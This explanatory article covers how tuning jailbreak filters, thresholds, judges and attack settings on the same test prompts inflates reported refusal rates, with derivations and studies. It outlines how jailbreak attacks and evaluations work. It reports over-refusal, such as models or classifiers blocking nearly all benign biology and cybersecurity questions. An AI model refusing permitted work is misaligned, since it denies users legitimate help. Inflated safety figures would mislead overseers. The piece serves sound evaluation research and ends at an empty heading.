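# Tuning jailbreak filters and attack settings on the prompts used to report safety: how much it distorts refusal rates, and what restores a valid estimate

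## What is double dipping in a jailbreak test?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give a harmful answer its developer meant it to refuse. In a jailbreak test, developers or outside researchers measure how often this happens by sending a system a set of harmful prompts, many of them disguised, and counting the refusals. The count appears in safety reports as a percentage. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

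Double dipping is using the same data to choose something and to report how well it performs. In a jailbreak test, this typically happens when a team tries several versions of a safety filter on its harmful prompts, keeps the version that blocked the most, and publishes the percentage that version blocked on those same prompts. The published figure tends to be too high because part of that version's lead was luck with those particular prompts, and the luck does not carry over to new ones. Nobody can tell from the figure alone whether the team double dipped, because that depends on how the team used the prompts beforehand.

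### How a jailbreak test works

A jailbreak test starts with a list of harmful goals. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510, ranging from cybercrime to harassment. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has 100, in ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies. A typical goal is a one-sentence request for a phishing email. Models often refuse such requests when they are plainly worded, so the tester applies an attack, a procedure that changes the request so the model is more likely to answer. Some attacks add a fixed phrase or rewrite the text in another encoding, while others automatically search through many variants.

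The transformed prompt then goes to the system under test, which usually includes more than the model. The developer puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation and fixes sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. The system often also has a filter, which is a classifier or set of rules that blocks prompts or responses separately from the model's own refusals. A classifier gives each text a risk score and blocks any text that scores above a threshold. OpenAI describes its protection for Astra as layered, with trained refusals in the model, classifiers around it, and detection of misuse after the fact.

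The last part of the test is the judge, the person, classifier or model that decides whether a response is harmful. Automatic judges vary a good deal in how often they agree with human experts. Chao and colleagues compared six of them with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and responses. A simple text-matching rule agreed with the experts 56% of the time, while the best judge, the language model Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt, agreed 90.7% of the time.

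Two numbers come out. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that the system blocks or declines to answer. The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals for which, in the judge's verdict, an attack obtained the harmful answer. Mazeika and colleagues write it as an average of verdicts:

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here xᵢ is one of N test prompts, f(xᵢ) is the model's response, y is the harmful behaviour the tester wants, and c is the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because in practice researchers count successful goals rather than successful attacks. A tester who sends fifty variants of one request and gets one harmful answer may record a success for that goal, even though the system refused forty-nine times.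 The attack success rate therefore equals one minus the refusal rate only when both are measured with the same tries, prompts and judge.

### Why over-refusal belongs next to the refusal rate

A system that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate, so a report also has to show over-refusal, which is how often the system blocks or declines harmless requests. Without it, readers can't tell whether a system with a high refusal rate is identifying harmful requests or just refusing most requests.

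*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was nearly useless on disguised requests because it refused almost all of them, harmful or not. The study used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and the 100 harmless requests that Chao and colleagues had matched to them by topic. For example, a request for a fake-charity scheme is paired with a question about businesses that have misused donations. Four small open models received every request twice, once in plain text and once with letters swapped for lookalike characters inside a template that announced the encoding. Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones in plain text, but 99% of both when they were disguised. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the disguised harmful requests and 30% of the disguised harmless ones. Anyone who saw only the results for harmful requests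 would have ranked Llama first. But the difference between the two refusal rates, which Zhang and colleagues call the harm gap, was zero for Llama and 61 percentage points for Qwen.

Commercial systems over-refuse too, sometimes on purpose. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing company Vals AI saw Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuse nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic said the classifiers on the later Fable 5.1 would still block some benign or borderline uses, to keep a wider safety margin. Readers need to see the over-refusal rate alongside the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests, as Anthropic presented them in its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5.

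Over-refusal makes choosing a threshold a trade-off. A lower threshold blocks more harmful and harmless prompts alike, so a team that looked only at harmful prompts would set it to zero. In practice, teams limit how many harmless prompts the filter may flag. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, looked for the threshold with the best F1 among those that flagged at most 1% of harmless prompts. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) To tune a threshold this way, a team needs a set of prompts.

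### Where test prompts can influence a choice

Double dipping can start as early as the filter's training data. Engineers will want to train on a jailbreak that gets through, and if it is also in the test, the next score will look better than it should. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which uses a production filter that keeps learning from new threats, guarded against this overlap. For each threat, it set aside the 30 or more examples that would seed the update, and only then drew the test set.

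The threshold is the easiest setting to tune, and tuning it often helps a lot. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of filters in Southeast Asian languages, two trained filters had their best F1 at thresholds around 0.1 and did worse as the threshold rose, though common practice is to leave it at 0.5. A team therefore has a good reason to adjust the threshold, and the test prompts are the most readily available data for doing so. Goehausen and Sousa complain that published filter evaluations often tune the threshold separately for each dataset and do not disclose the result. They acknowledge that, to compare their own filter with rivals at equal false-alarm rates, they reset its threshold on the same rows they then scored. They call this "double-dipping" and expect it to overstate the result slightly. They say this doesn't apply to their headline figure because its threshold came from separate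 validation data. Elsewhere, though, the paper describes a search for that threshold over the same predictions that were scored, which would be a mild case of the same fault. With one threshold and 12,111 samples, the effect is probably tiny.

Double dipping can also happen more slowly, through changes to block rules and the system prompt. An engineer reads the jailbreaks that succeeded, writes a rule or an instruction against them, and runs the test again. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against new models, which is a sensible way to check that repaired faults stay repaired. But a score on those prompts measures how well the repairs work, so it can't be used as the refusal rate on jailbreaks that nobody has seen yet.

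A team can also choose its judge by the score, even without bad intent, by settling on the one that makes its system look best. Chao and colleagues used a better criterion, agreement with experts, but the 90.7% agreement they report for the chosen judge comes from the same 300 examples they used to choose it.

Testers can also tune the elicitation settings, which are the prompt wording, temperature, number of tries and tools they use to draw out harmful behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the prompts used to build an attack may include those on which it is later scored. Mazeika and colleagues found several earlier papers that scored an attack on the metric it had optimised, which they say can lead to "substantial gaming". Even the response length that the tester allowed changed attack success rates by up to 30% under the text-matching judges of earlier work. Attackers tune to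 lower the refusal rate and defenders to raise it, so the direction of the error depends on who did the tuning.

The final choice is which results to publish. A team that runs six benchmarks and reports only the four favorable ones has used its results on the test prompts to choose what to report, even if it tuned nothing.

Researchers already know about this problem. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, split their 510 behaviours into 100 for validation and 410 for testing, and forbade anyone to tune attacks or defences on the test behaviours or on others with the same meaning.

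### The term's origin in brain imaging

The term "double dipping" in this sense comes from neuroscience. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues at the US National Institute of Mental Health defined it as using the same data to select something and to analyze what was selected. They noted that statisticians and computer scientists already understood the danger well, but neuroscientists still made the error.

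The typical case involves functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records activity at about 100,000 points in the brain, called voxels. A researcher looks for voxels that responded more strongly to picture A than to picture B, then uses the same recording to measure how much more strongly those voxels respond to A. Because every recording contains noise, the search favours voxels where noise made the response to A look stronger relative to B, and the measurement then counts that noise as part of the effect.

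Kriegeskorte and colleagues ran a common analysis that uses brain activity to identify what kind of object a person is looking at and which task they are doing. It was right over 90% of the time on both questions, where guessing would be right half the time. They then ran it on random numbers and got equivalent accuracy. The analysis had used all the data to choose voxels before dividing the data into training and test halves. When they chose the voxels from independent data, accuracy on the random numbers dropped to chance. On the real recordings, the analysis could no longer identify the task, but it still identified the kind of object about 75% of the time, so the original method had exaggerated a real effect. Likewise, if a jailbreak tester picks a filter using all the prompts, splitting them afterwards doesn't remove the bias, because the test prompts have already influenced the choice.

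Kriegeskorte and colleagues also reviewed 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, and found that 57 (42%) contained at least one analysis with the fault. Another 20 (14%) gave too little detail to judge. They did not think the main claims of all 57 papers were wrong, since a claim may not rest on the faulty analysis, and they could not measure how severe the distortions were. They also distinguished distorted estimates from the selective reporting of accurate ones, as with the team that publishes four benchmarks out of six.

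Later writers applied the term beyond brain scans. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* uses it for any case where the same data serve first to define what to test and then to test it. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes how researchers slip into it by alternating for months between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests until they lose track of which came first. A filter team that checks the same prompts after every change works in much the same way.

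### Selection, leakage and a change of population

When a filter scores well in its developer's test and badly afterwards, people tend to say that it "overfitted" without saying which of three different problems they mean.

Selection means choosing among several candidates by their test scores. It inflates the winner's score even if no filter ever trained on a test prompt. Leakage means that test prompts, or close copies of them, were in the training data of the filter or the model. This can happen with a single candidate. A change of population means that the new prompts differ in kind from the old ones, for example because they come from another source or use another style of attack. In that case, the original score may have been a fair estimate for the old kind of prompt, and the drop is not evidence that anyone tuned on the test. The problem is the estimand, the exact real-world quantity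 that a reported number should estimate. The team measured refusal of one kind of prompt, but its readers wanted to know about another.

Testing on new prompts of the same kind will reveal both selection and leakage, but distinguishing them requires searching the training data. Such a test can't show how the filter will perform on other kinds of prompts.

In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) distinguish leakage from selection, though their advice is for a different task, labelling texts for social research. To prevent leakage, they tell researchers to keep expert-labelled examples out of prompts and training data. To limit selection, they recommend setting a target accuracy beforehand, so that researchers know when to stop improving the prompt.

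Selection, leakage and a change of population often occur together. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) describe a small company's filter for jailbreaks and similar attacks. They tuned its threshold on 50 prompts written by a language model. Moving the threshold from the customary 0.5 to 0.65 raised F1 on those prompts from 0.77 to 0.92, but F1 on the 200 requests of JailbreakBench was 0.71. Selection probably accounts for some of the fall, because they picked the threshold on the 50 prompts. Leakage may account for some too, because, as they acknowledge, the model that wrote those prompts could have reproduced publicly known attacks. The population also changed, since JailbreakBench consists of plain requests with no attack wrapped around them. Nobody can tell from the published figures how much each contributed. Even the 0.71 makes the filter look better than it is, because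 it is the best result of a second threshold search on JailbreakBench itself, and a filter that flagged all 200 requests would have scored 0.67.

A rival filter in the same comparison scored 1.00 on the 50 prompts but 0.00 on JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues attribute the drop to memorisation. They may be right, but a detector designed to find hidden instructions may also miss a plain harmful request because it contains none.

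### A team with 100 prompts and 20 settings

To isolate the effect of selection, suppose a team has 100 harmful prompts, as many as in JailbreakBench, and 20 candidate settings for its filter, which differ in their thresholds and block rules. The model, system prompt, attack and judge stay the same, and the team tries each prompt once per setting. The filter was not trained on any of these prompts. All 20 settings keep over-refusal on 100 harmless prompts below a limit set in advance, so the team compares them only by their refusal rate on the harmful prompts. It keeps the setting with the highest rate and puts that rate in its safety report.

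The 100 harmful prompts are the selection set, meaning the prompts whose scores decide which setting the team keeps. Suppose a colleague had collected 100 more prompts from the same source and kept them unused until the choice was final. Those would be a held-out set, meaning prompts that played no part in any choice before the final score. The inflation is the winning setting's refusal rate on the selection set minus its refusal rate on the held-out set, in percentage points. A single comparison also picks up chance differences between the two sets, so the quantity to work out is the inflation the team should expect on average.

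## How much does picking the best of several settings inflate a refusal rate?

Suppose that each of the team's 20 settings would refuse 90% of an endless supply of prompts from the same source, so all 20 are equally safe. On a sample of 100 prompts, their scores will still differ by chance. The team keeps the setting with the highest score and reports that score, say 95%. On new prompts, that setting will refuse about 90%.

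The best of several noisy scores tends to exceed the winner's true value, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. A manager who picks the project with the highest estimated value should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate was unbiased. Fang and colleagues point out that the effect applies to any comparison of alternatives on one labelled dataset, including comparisons of questionnaires.

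### Deriving the inflation

If a setting refuses each prompt with probability p, its refusal rate on n prompts has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of √(p(1−p)/n). With p = 0.9 and n = 100, that is √(0.09/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. This formula assumes the prompts are unrelated. A hundred rewordings of ten requests would give less information than 100 unrelated prompts.

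Next, we can approximate each setting's score as 90% plus 3 points times a draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winning score is then 90% plus 3 points times the largest of 20 such draws. We write κ for the expected value of the largest of K draws, which is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, and 1.87 for 20.

The winner's luck on the selection set tells the team nothing about its luck on a held-out set, so its expected held-out score is still p. Subtracting gives

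expected inflation ≈ κ × √(p(1−p)/n)

In the example this is 1.87 × 3 = 5.6 points, so the team should expect to report 95.6%.

The normal approximation slightly overstates the effect, because a refusal rate can't exceed 100% and the real distribution has a shorter tail on that side. For an exact calculation, let X be the number of harmful prompts that get past one setting. The best of 20 independent settings has at least j failures only if all 20 do, which has probability P(X ≥ j)²⁰. Summing these probabilities over j = 1, 2, 3, ... gives the best setting's expected number of failures, 4.8. The inflation is therefore about 5.2 points, and a system that fails on 10% of harmful prompts is reported as failing on about 4.8%.

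Each of these 20 settings has about a 6% chance of scoring 95% or better, but the chance that at least one of them does is 69%.

| Settings compared | κ | Inflation with 100 prompts, formula | Inflation with 100 prompts, exact | Inflation with 1,000 prompts, formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 points | 1.7 points | 0.5 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 points | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |
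| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 points | 4.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 points | 5.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 points | 6.7 points | 2.4 points |

Inflation grows fastest over the first few alternatives. Going from one setting to five adds about as much as going from five to 100. Inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so ten times as many prompts cut it by a factor of about 3.2. With 20 settings, the team would need roughly 3,100 prompts to bring it under one percentage point.

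These are averages over many repetitions. In any one comparison, the held-out score has its own 3-point standard error, and about 3% of the time the winner will do better on the held-out prompts than on the prompts used to choose it. Seeing no drop on one held-out set of 100 therefore doesn't show that there was no inflation. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that people tend to confuse: which candidate looked best on the sample, and how well the whole routine of tuning and then deploying would do on fresh data, which is what someone reading a safety report wants to know.

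When refusal rates are very high, picking the best setting can hide every failure while inflating the rate only slightly. Suppose each of the 20 settings truly refuses 99% of prompts. Each has a 37% chance of refusing all 100 test prompts, so if the settings are independent, at least one almost certainly will. The team then reports a refusal rate of 100%, which is only one point too high but shows no failures for a system that fails on 1% of prompts.

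Softer selection inflates less. If the team picks at random among its five best scorers, or picks the cheapest of them to run, the expected inflation falls from 5.6 points to 3.6. (This assumes that cost has nothing to do with which settings were lucky.)

### Settings scored on the same prompts

The calculation so far treats the 20 chance errors as independent, but they are correlated because the team runs every setting on the same 100 prompts. If the sample happens to contain a lot of easy prompts, all 20 scores go up together, and no setting gains an advantage over the others.

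To see what this does, split each setting's chance error into a part common to all the settings and a part of its own. If any two settings' errors have correlation ρ, the part of its own has a standard deviation of √(1−ρ) times the full standard error. Only that part affects who wins, and the common part averages out to zero, so

expected inflation ≈ κ × standard error × √(1−ρ)

With a correlation of 0.75, the square root is one half, so the inflation falls from 5.6 points to 2.8. The error common to all settings still makes the reported figure uncertain by a few points, but it is as likely to lower the figure as to raise it.

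A team can calculate the correlation ρ from its own logs by counting the prompts that one setting refused and another didn't. If two settings with the same refusal rate p disagree in this way on a share d of prompts, then 1−ρ = d/(2p(1−p)). Independent settings with a 90% refusal rate would disagree on 18% of prompts. If they actually disagree on 4.5%, the correlation is 0.75. Substituting the expression for 1−ρ into the formula cancels p and leaves κ × √(d/2n). Prompts that all settings refuse or all let through add nothing to the inflation.

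How similar candidates are depends on what the team varies. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 image classifiers on the ImageNet photo benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. By the formula above, that much agreement cuts the inflation to a little under two-thirds of its independent value. They offer this similarity as one reason why researchers have reused ImageNet for years with little visible overfitting. Another reason is the size of the test set. With 50,000 images, even a standard calculation that ignores similarity lets researchers test 257,397 classifiers and be 95% confident that every score is within one percentage point of its true value. Jailbreak test sets with a few hundred prompts are too small to offer this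 protection.

Language models given different instructions may disagree more. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better. The tasks were sorting questions, sorting bank customers' messages and solving school mathematics, so none of the data is about safety. Their measurements imply that the error specific to each rewrite would be roughly 1 to 3.5 points on a 100-item test. The 3 points in the running example are near the top of that range. Random sampling of the model's answers would add to this noise, because a setting can then pass, by chance, a prompt that an equally good setting fails.

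### When one setting really is better

In practice the 20 settings won't be equally good, so part of the top scorer's lead is real, and a team that picks the top scorer will usually get a better filter than one that picks at random.

Proposition 1 of Hu and Tang gives the split. Suppose the candidates' true rates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and each score has its own independent normal noise with standard deviation e. The measured scores then differ from one another with standard deviation σ = √(s² + e²). Let h² = s²/σ², the share of that variation that is real. On a fresh selection set, the winner's expected lead over the average candidate is

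measured lead = κσ

true lead = h² × κσ

and the rest, (1−h²) × κσ, is luck. A high score is partly merit and partly luck, and the winner's lead divides in the same proportion as the variance does.

Suppose the team's 20 settings again have a correlation of 0.75, so that each has 1.5 points of noise of its own, and that their true refusal rates average 90% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Then σ is 2.12 points and h² is one half. The winner's measured lead over the average is 1.87 × 2.12 = 4.0 points, of which 2.0 are real. The team reports 94% for a setting whose true rate is 92%, so choosing was worthwhile, but the reported gain is twice the real one.

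The inflation in this case is 2.0 points, compared with 2.8 when the settings were equally good. Real differences shrink it by a further factor of √(1−h²), so the whole formula is

expected inflation ≈ κ × standard error × √(1−ρ) × √(1−h²)

This decline is slower than first reported. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options and originally reported that the expected disappointment fell from 0.85 standard errors when the options were equal to 0.22 when their true values were one standard error apart. In a 2007 correction, they traced those figures to a mistake in the simulation and replaced the 0.22 with 0.54. When the true values are two standard errors apart, the expected disappointment is still 0.21, even though the chooser picks the best option 92% of the time.

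The normal model also assumes that the settings spread out smoothly. If 17 of the 20 settings are too poor to be picked and the other three are equally good, the team is choosing among only three. With independent errors of 3 points, the inflation is then 2.5 points, not 5.6. Counting every setting tried can therefore overstate the inflation.

A team can also use the proposition to correct its own figure by shrinking the winner's lead over the average of all the candidates. The team estimates e from the disagreements between settings, subtracts e² from the observed variance of the scores to get s², and multiplies the lead by h². In the example, this lowers the reported rate from 94% to 92%. When Hu and Tang tried this on 16-item selection sets, the winners' average measured advantage differed from the held-out average by 5.0 points before shrinking and by at most 0.6 points afterwards.

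The correction works better on average than for any one team, because a single run gives only a rough estimate of h². It also can't remove luck that all the settings share, and it assumes that the team fixed its candidates before scoring them. The proposition doesn't cover cases like Hu and Tang's, where models reused the same items over many rounds and the gap between selection score and held-out score reached 13 to 20 points with 16 items.

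### One threshold compared with a patch for every failure

When engineers adjust a filter after seeing which prompts got through, instead of choosing from a fixed set of settings, the inflation in the refusal rate depends on how closely they can fit the filter to individual prompts.

First, suppose a team adjusts only the threshold. It runs 100 harmful prompts through a finished filter and sets the threshold just below the lowest risk score, so the filter blocks all 100. A new harmful prompt from the same source gets through only if its score is lower than all the others. Before anyone looks at the scores, each of the 101 prompts is equally likely to have the lowest one, so the chance is 1/101. In general, a threshold set this way on n prompts misses on average at most 1/(n+1) of new prompts from the same source. The team reports a 100% refusal rate, but the true rate averages 99%, so the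 inflation is one point.

That argument needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) uses the same ranking argument and also calculates how much the result varies between samples. With 100 prompts, about one sample in twenty would give a threshold that misses more than 3% of new prompts. The argument does require the team to finish the filter before setting the threshold. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) state this condition explicitly in *ConformalGuard*, where they apply the rule to language-model classifiers. If engineers had trained the filter on the same 100 prompts, those prompts would tend to get higher risk scores than new ones, and the 1/(n+1) figure would no longer hold.

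A team can also inflate the refusal rate without changing the threshold. Suppose its filter refuses 90 of the 100 prompts, and an engineer adds ten rules, each of which blocks the exact text of one prompt that got through. The next run gives 100%, but the refusal rate on fresh prompts is still 90%, because no new prompt will match any of the ten texts. A bigger test doesn't reduce this 10-point inflation. With 1,000 prompts, the engineer would write about 100 rules and the report would again give 100%.

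| Kind of tuning | Reported and true rate, 100 prompts | Reported and true rate, 1,000 prompts | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the best of 20 equally good, independent settings | 95%, true 90% | 92%, true 90% | Within the team's limit |
| Lower one threshold until it catches every prompt | 100%, true 99% | 100%, true 99.9% | Rises, sometimes steeply |
| Block the exact text of each prompt that got through | 100%, true 90% | 100%, true 90% | Unchanged |

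The threshold can fit far fewer patterns than the patches can. When the 100 prompts are sorted by risk score, a threshold splits the list at a single point, so it can produce only 101 different patterns of blocked and unblocked prompts. The patches are exact-text rules, which can produce all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) patterns, so some set of patches will perfectly fit whatever accidents the sample contains.

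Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a general limit with this logic. The expected bias of a reported result is at most σ√(2I/n), where σ here stands for the noise in a single observation and I measures how much the choice of result depends on the noise in the data. If the team reports a score from held-out prompts, I is zero and so is the bias. For the best of K equally good, independent settings, I is the natural logarithm of K, which is why the table of inflation grows so slowly with K. (The limit is generous: for 20 settings it allows 7.3 points where the formula gives 5.6.)

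Treating each pattern as an option gives a rough comparison of thresholds and patches. For a threshold, the natural logarithm of the number of patterns, divided by the number of prompts, is 0.05 with 100 prompts and 0.007 with 1,000, so luck can inflate the refusal rate less on a larger test. For exact-text patches, the ratio is 0.69 at any test size.

Most real block rules do better than exact-text patches, because a rule against a phrase that several successful jailbreaks share will also stop some new ones. If the engineer's ten rules together stop half of the fresh prompts that would otherwise get through, the true refusal rate rises to 95%. The score on the old prompts is 100% either way, so the inflation is now 5 points.

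Keeping many changes can also inflate the score more than keeping one. If an engineer tries 20 rules and keeps every rule that raised the score, the chance gains from each add up. Mania and colleagues report that for k classifiers chosen before anyone sees the n test examples, the error grows like √(log k/n), but simply combining k classifiers according to their scores can raise it to √(k/n). With k = 20 and n = 100, those expressions are 0.17 and 0.45. They describe growth rates and worst cases, so they don't predict the error for a particular filter. Mania and colleagues stress that real benchmarks have been much more reliable than the worst case implies.

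Picking the threshold inflates the refusal rate only slightly, but a stricter threshold can block many more harmless statements. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three filters and tested them on 100 toxic and 100 harmless statements, which are simpler than jailbreaks. They compared a threshold that balanced the two kinds of error with one set at the lowest score of any toxic statement. For the filter built on BERT, an older and smaller language model, the stricter threshold raised the share of toxic statements caught from 86% to 100%. Their precision figures imply that it also raised the number of harmless statements blocked from 6 to 59. For the filter built on GPT-2, that number rose from 25 to 83. The filter built on Llama-3.1-8B caught all 100 toxic statements at its balanced threshold and blocked only 3 harmless ones.

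Kezins and colleagues also found toxic statements elsewhere in their collection of 10,000 that scored far below even the strict thresholds. The 1/(n+1) rule predicts such misses, since a miss rate of one in 101 would come to about a hundred statements in a collection that size.

A filter that gives few distinct scores may exceed its false-alarm limit on new data, even if its threshold was tuned on a large validation set. Bista and colleagues tuned thresholds on a validation set of emails so that phishing and spam filters would flag no more than 1% of legitimate messages. A fine-tuned BERT, which produced 1,176 distinct scores, flagged 0.8% of new legitimate emails. Claude Sonnet 4 produced only 11 distinct scores and flagged 4.0%. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, so chance would rarely move the rate by more than half a point, and selection can't explain the overshoot. The researchers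 attribute it to the coarse scores, which leave few places to put a threshold. A stricter threshold cut Claude's false alarms to 0.8%, but the share of phishing and spam it caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

Pressure to reduce over-refusal can also reintroduce the winner's curse. Suppose a team calibrates its filter's threshold on 20 separate samples of 100 harmful prompts, each time aiming to catch about 90%, and then keeps the most lenient threshold because it blocks the fewest harmless requests. Each threshold is fair by itself, but the most lenient one comes from the sample whose prompts happened to be easiest to catch. *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (2026) derives the expected loss from this kind of choice, which is again κ times a standard deviation. Here that is about 5.5 points, so the filter would catch roughly 85% of fresh harmful prompts instead of 90%.

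## How large are the gaps that experiments have measured?

Few studies publish refusal rates for both the prompts used to select settings and held-out prompts, so direct measurements of inflation are scarce. The most thorough experiment, by Hu and Tang, uses classification and arithmetic tasks, so its figures apply to jailbreak tests only after some conversion.

### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

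In Hu and Tang's main experiment, a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instruction to improve it, starting from one sentence such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model receives the current instruction and four mistakes made under it, then writes four new versions, for about 80 in total. A program scores every version on the same n items and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. The researchers then compare the final instruction's score on those n items with its accuracy on 600 held-out items.

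The three tasks are TREC (sorting questions by type of answer), Banking77 (bank customers' messages) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The models are Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each figure in the table is an average over eight runs, in percentage points. "Real gain" means the improvement over the starting instruction on held-out items.

| Model and task | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 64 items | Inflation, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
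| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The drop was statistically significant in every row except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. Banking77 is also the clearest case of false progress, because with 16 items the score on the selection set rose by 12.5 points over the run while held-out accuracy fell slightly. On TREC, the instructions did improve a lot, but the scores were still inflated.

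The formula for picking the best of several settings predicts a drop of about this size. Using sixteen times as many items cuts the noise to a quarter, so inflation should fall fourfold if all the rewrites are equally good, and up to sixteenfold if they differ so much that noise rarely changes which one is picked. The observed drops range from fourfold on GSM8K to about thirteenfold on TREC with the larger model.

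The formula also predicts the overstatement fairly well in the first round, before the loop has reused any items. Hu and Tang adapted it to count only the rewrites that the loop kept. With 16 items, the adapted formula predicted that first-round gains would be overstated by 9.0 points on average, and the actual average was 9.1. Predictions for individual settings were less accurate. For the smaller model, the formula predicted 5.9 points on TREC, where the actual figure was 1.9, and 7.0 on Banking77, where it was 12.9.

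Inflation then grew as the loop kept reusing its items. With 16 items, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20, after adjusting for how much chance had raised or lowered the starting instruction's score on those items.

Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't solve the problem. Under one rule, the loop picked a winner on half of its items and kept it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half. With 16 items, the final scores were still 10 to 18 points too high, because the loop reused both halves in every round and so neither provided an independent check. Another rule kept a rewrite only if its advantage was statistically significant. With 16 items, that rule accepted only three rewrites in 32 runs, and on TREC it missed most of the real improvement.

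Engineers who tune a filter usually read the failures from the same test they tune on. In the main runs, the mistakes shown to the model came from a separate pool. In earlier exploratory runs, the model saw failures from its selection set, and late-run inflation with 16 items was 16.5 points, compared with 13.6 in the main runs. That difference is small enough to be chance, and the two groups of runs also covered different combinations of models and tasks.

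A jailbreak test with 100 prompts and a refusal rate near 90% would probably show less inflation than the figures in the 64-item column. Going from 64 to 100 prompts multiplies the noise by 0.8, and a 90% rate is about 0.6 times as noisy as a rate near 50%. Together, these adjustments reduce 5 to 12 points of inflation to roughly 3 to 6. This conversion is crude because it assumes that versions of a filter disagree about as often as rewritten instructions do.

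### Two automatic prompt optimizers

Hu and Tang also tested two programs that tune instructions automatically. GEPA rewrites an instruction after analysing failures and returns the version that scores best on a validation set it reuses throughout. MIPROv2 generates a pool of instructions, 16 in this test, and searches it for the one with the best validation score. Both programs therefore use the validation set as the selection set. Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks, and a larger model wrote the instructions. The table compares the gain implied by the validation scores with the gain on the 600 held-out items, averaged over five runs.

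| Optimizer and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

On TREC with 16 items, GEPA's validation scores implied a gain of 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. The final score was 14.1 points too high, and the starting instruction's score on those 16 items was, by chance, 5.5 points too low. A safety team that reports how much a new filter raised its refusal rate may likewise overstate the improvement by more than it overstates the final rate.

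With 256 items, the reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points. For GEPA, part of the difference between the 16-item and 256-item results comes from the search budget. Both versions could score 1,000 answers, and a full pass over 256 items uses about a quarter of that, so GEPA found only three candidates with the larger set. In a longer search, the 16-item version found 91 candidates, and its overstatement of the gain on TREC grew to 26.5 points.

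GEPA's real gains were about the same with 16 validation items as with 256, so the small validation set mainly distorted the reported figure. MIPROv2's real gain on TREC, however, was half as large with 16 items as with 256. The paper that introduced GEPA reported accuracy on separate test sets, so these results don't cast doubt on its published gains.

Overstatement is a bigger problem when there is little left to improve, as when a team refines a filter that already works well. When GEPA started from its own best earlier instruction, its reported gain with 16 items was 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77. These larger gaps were also 1.5 to 1.9 times what the formula predicted, probably because GEPA had already used the validation scores to choose which candidates to build on.

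### A search over safety guardrails

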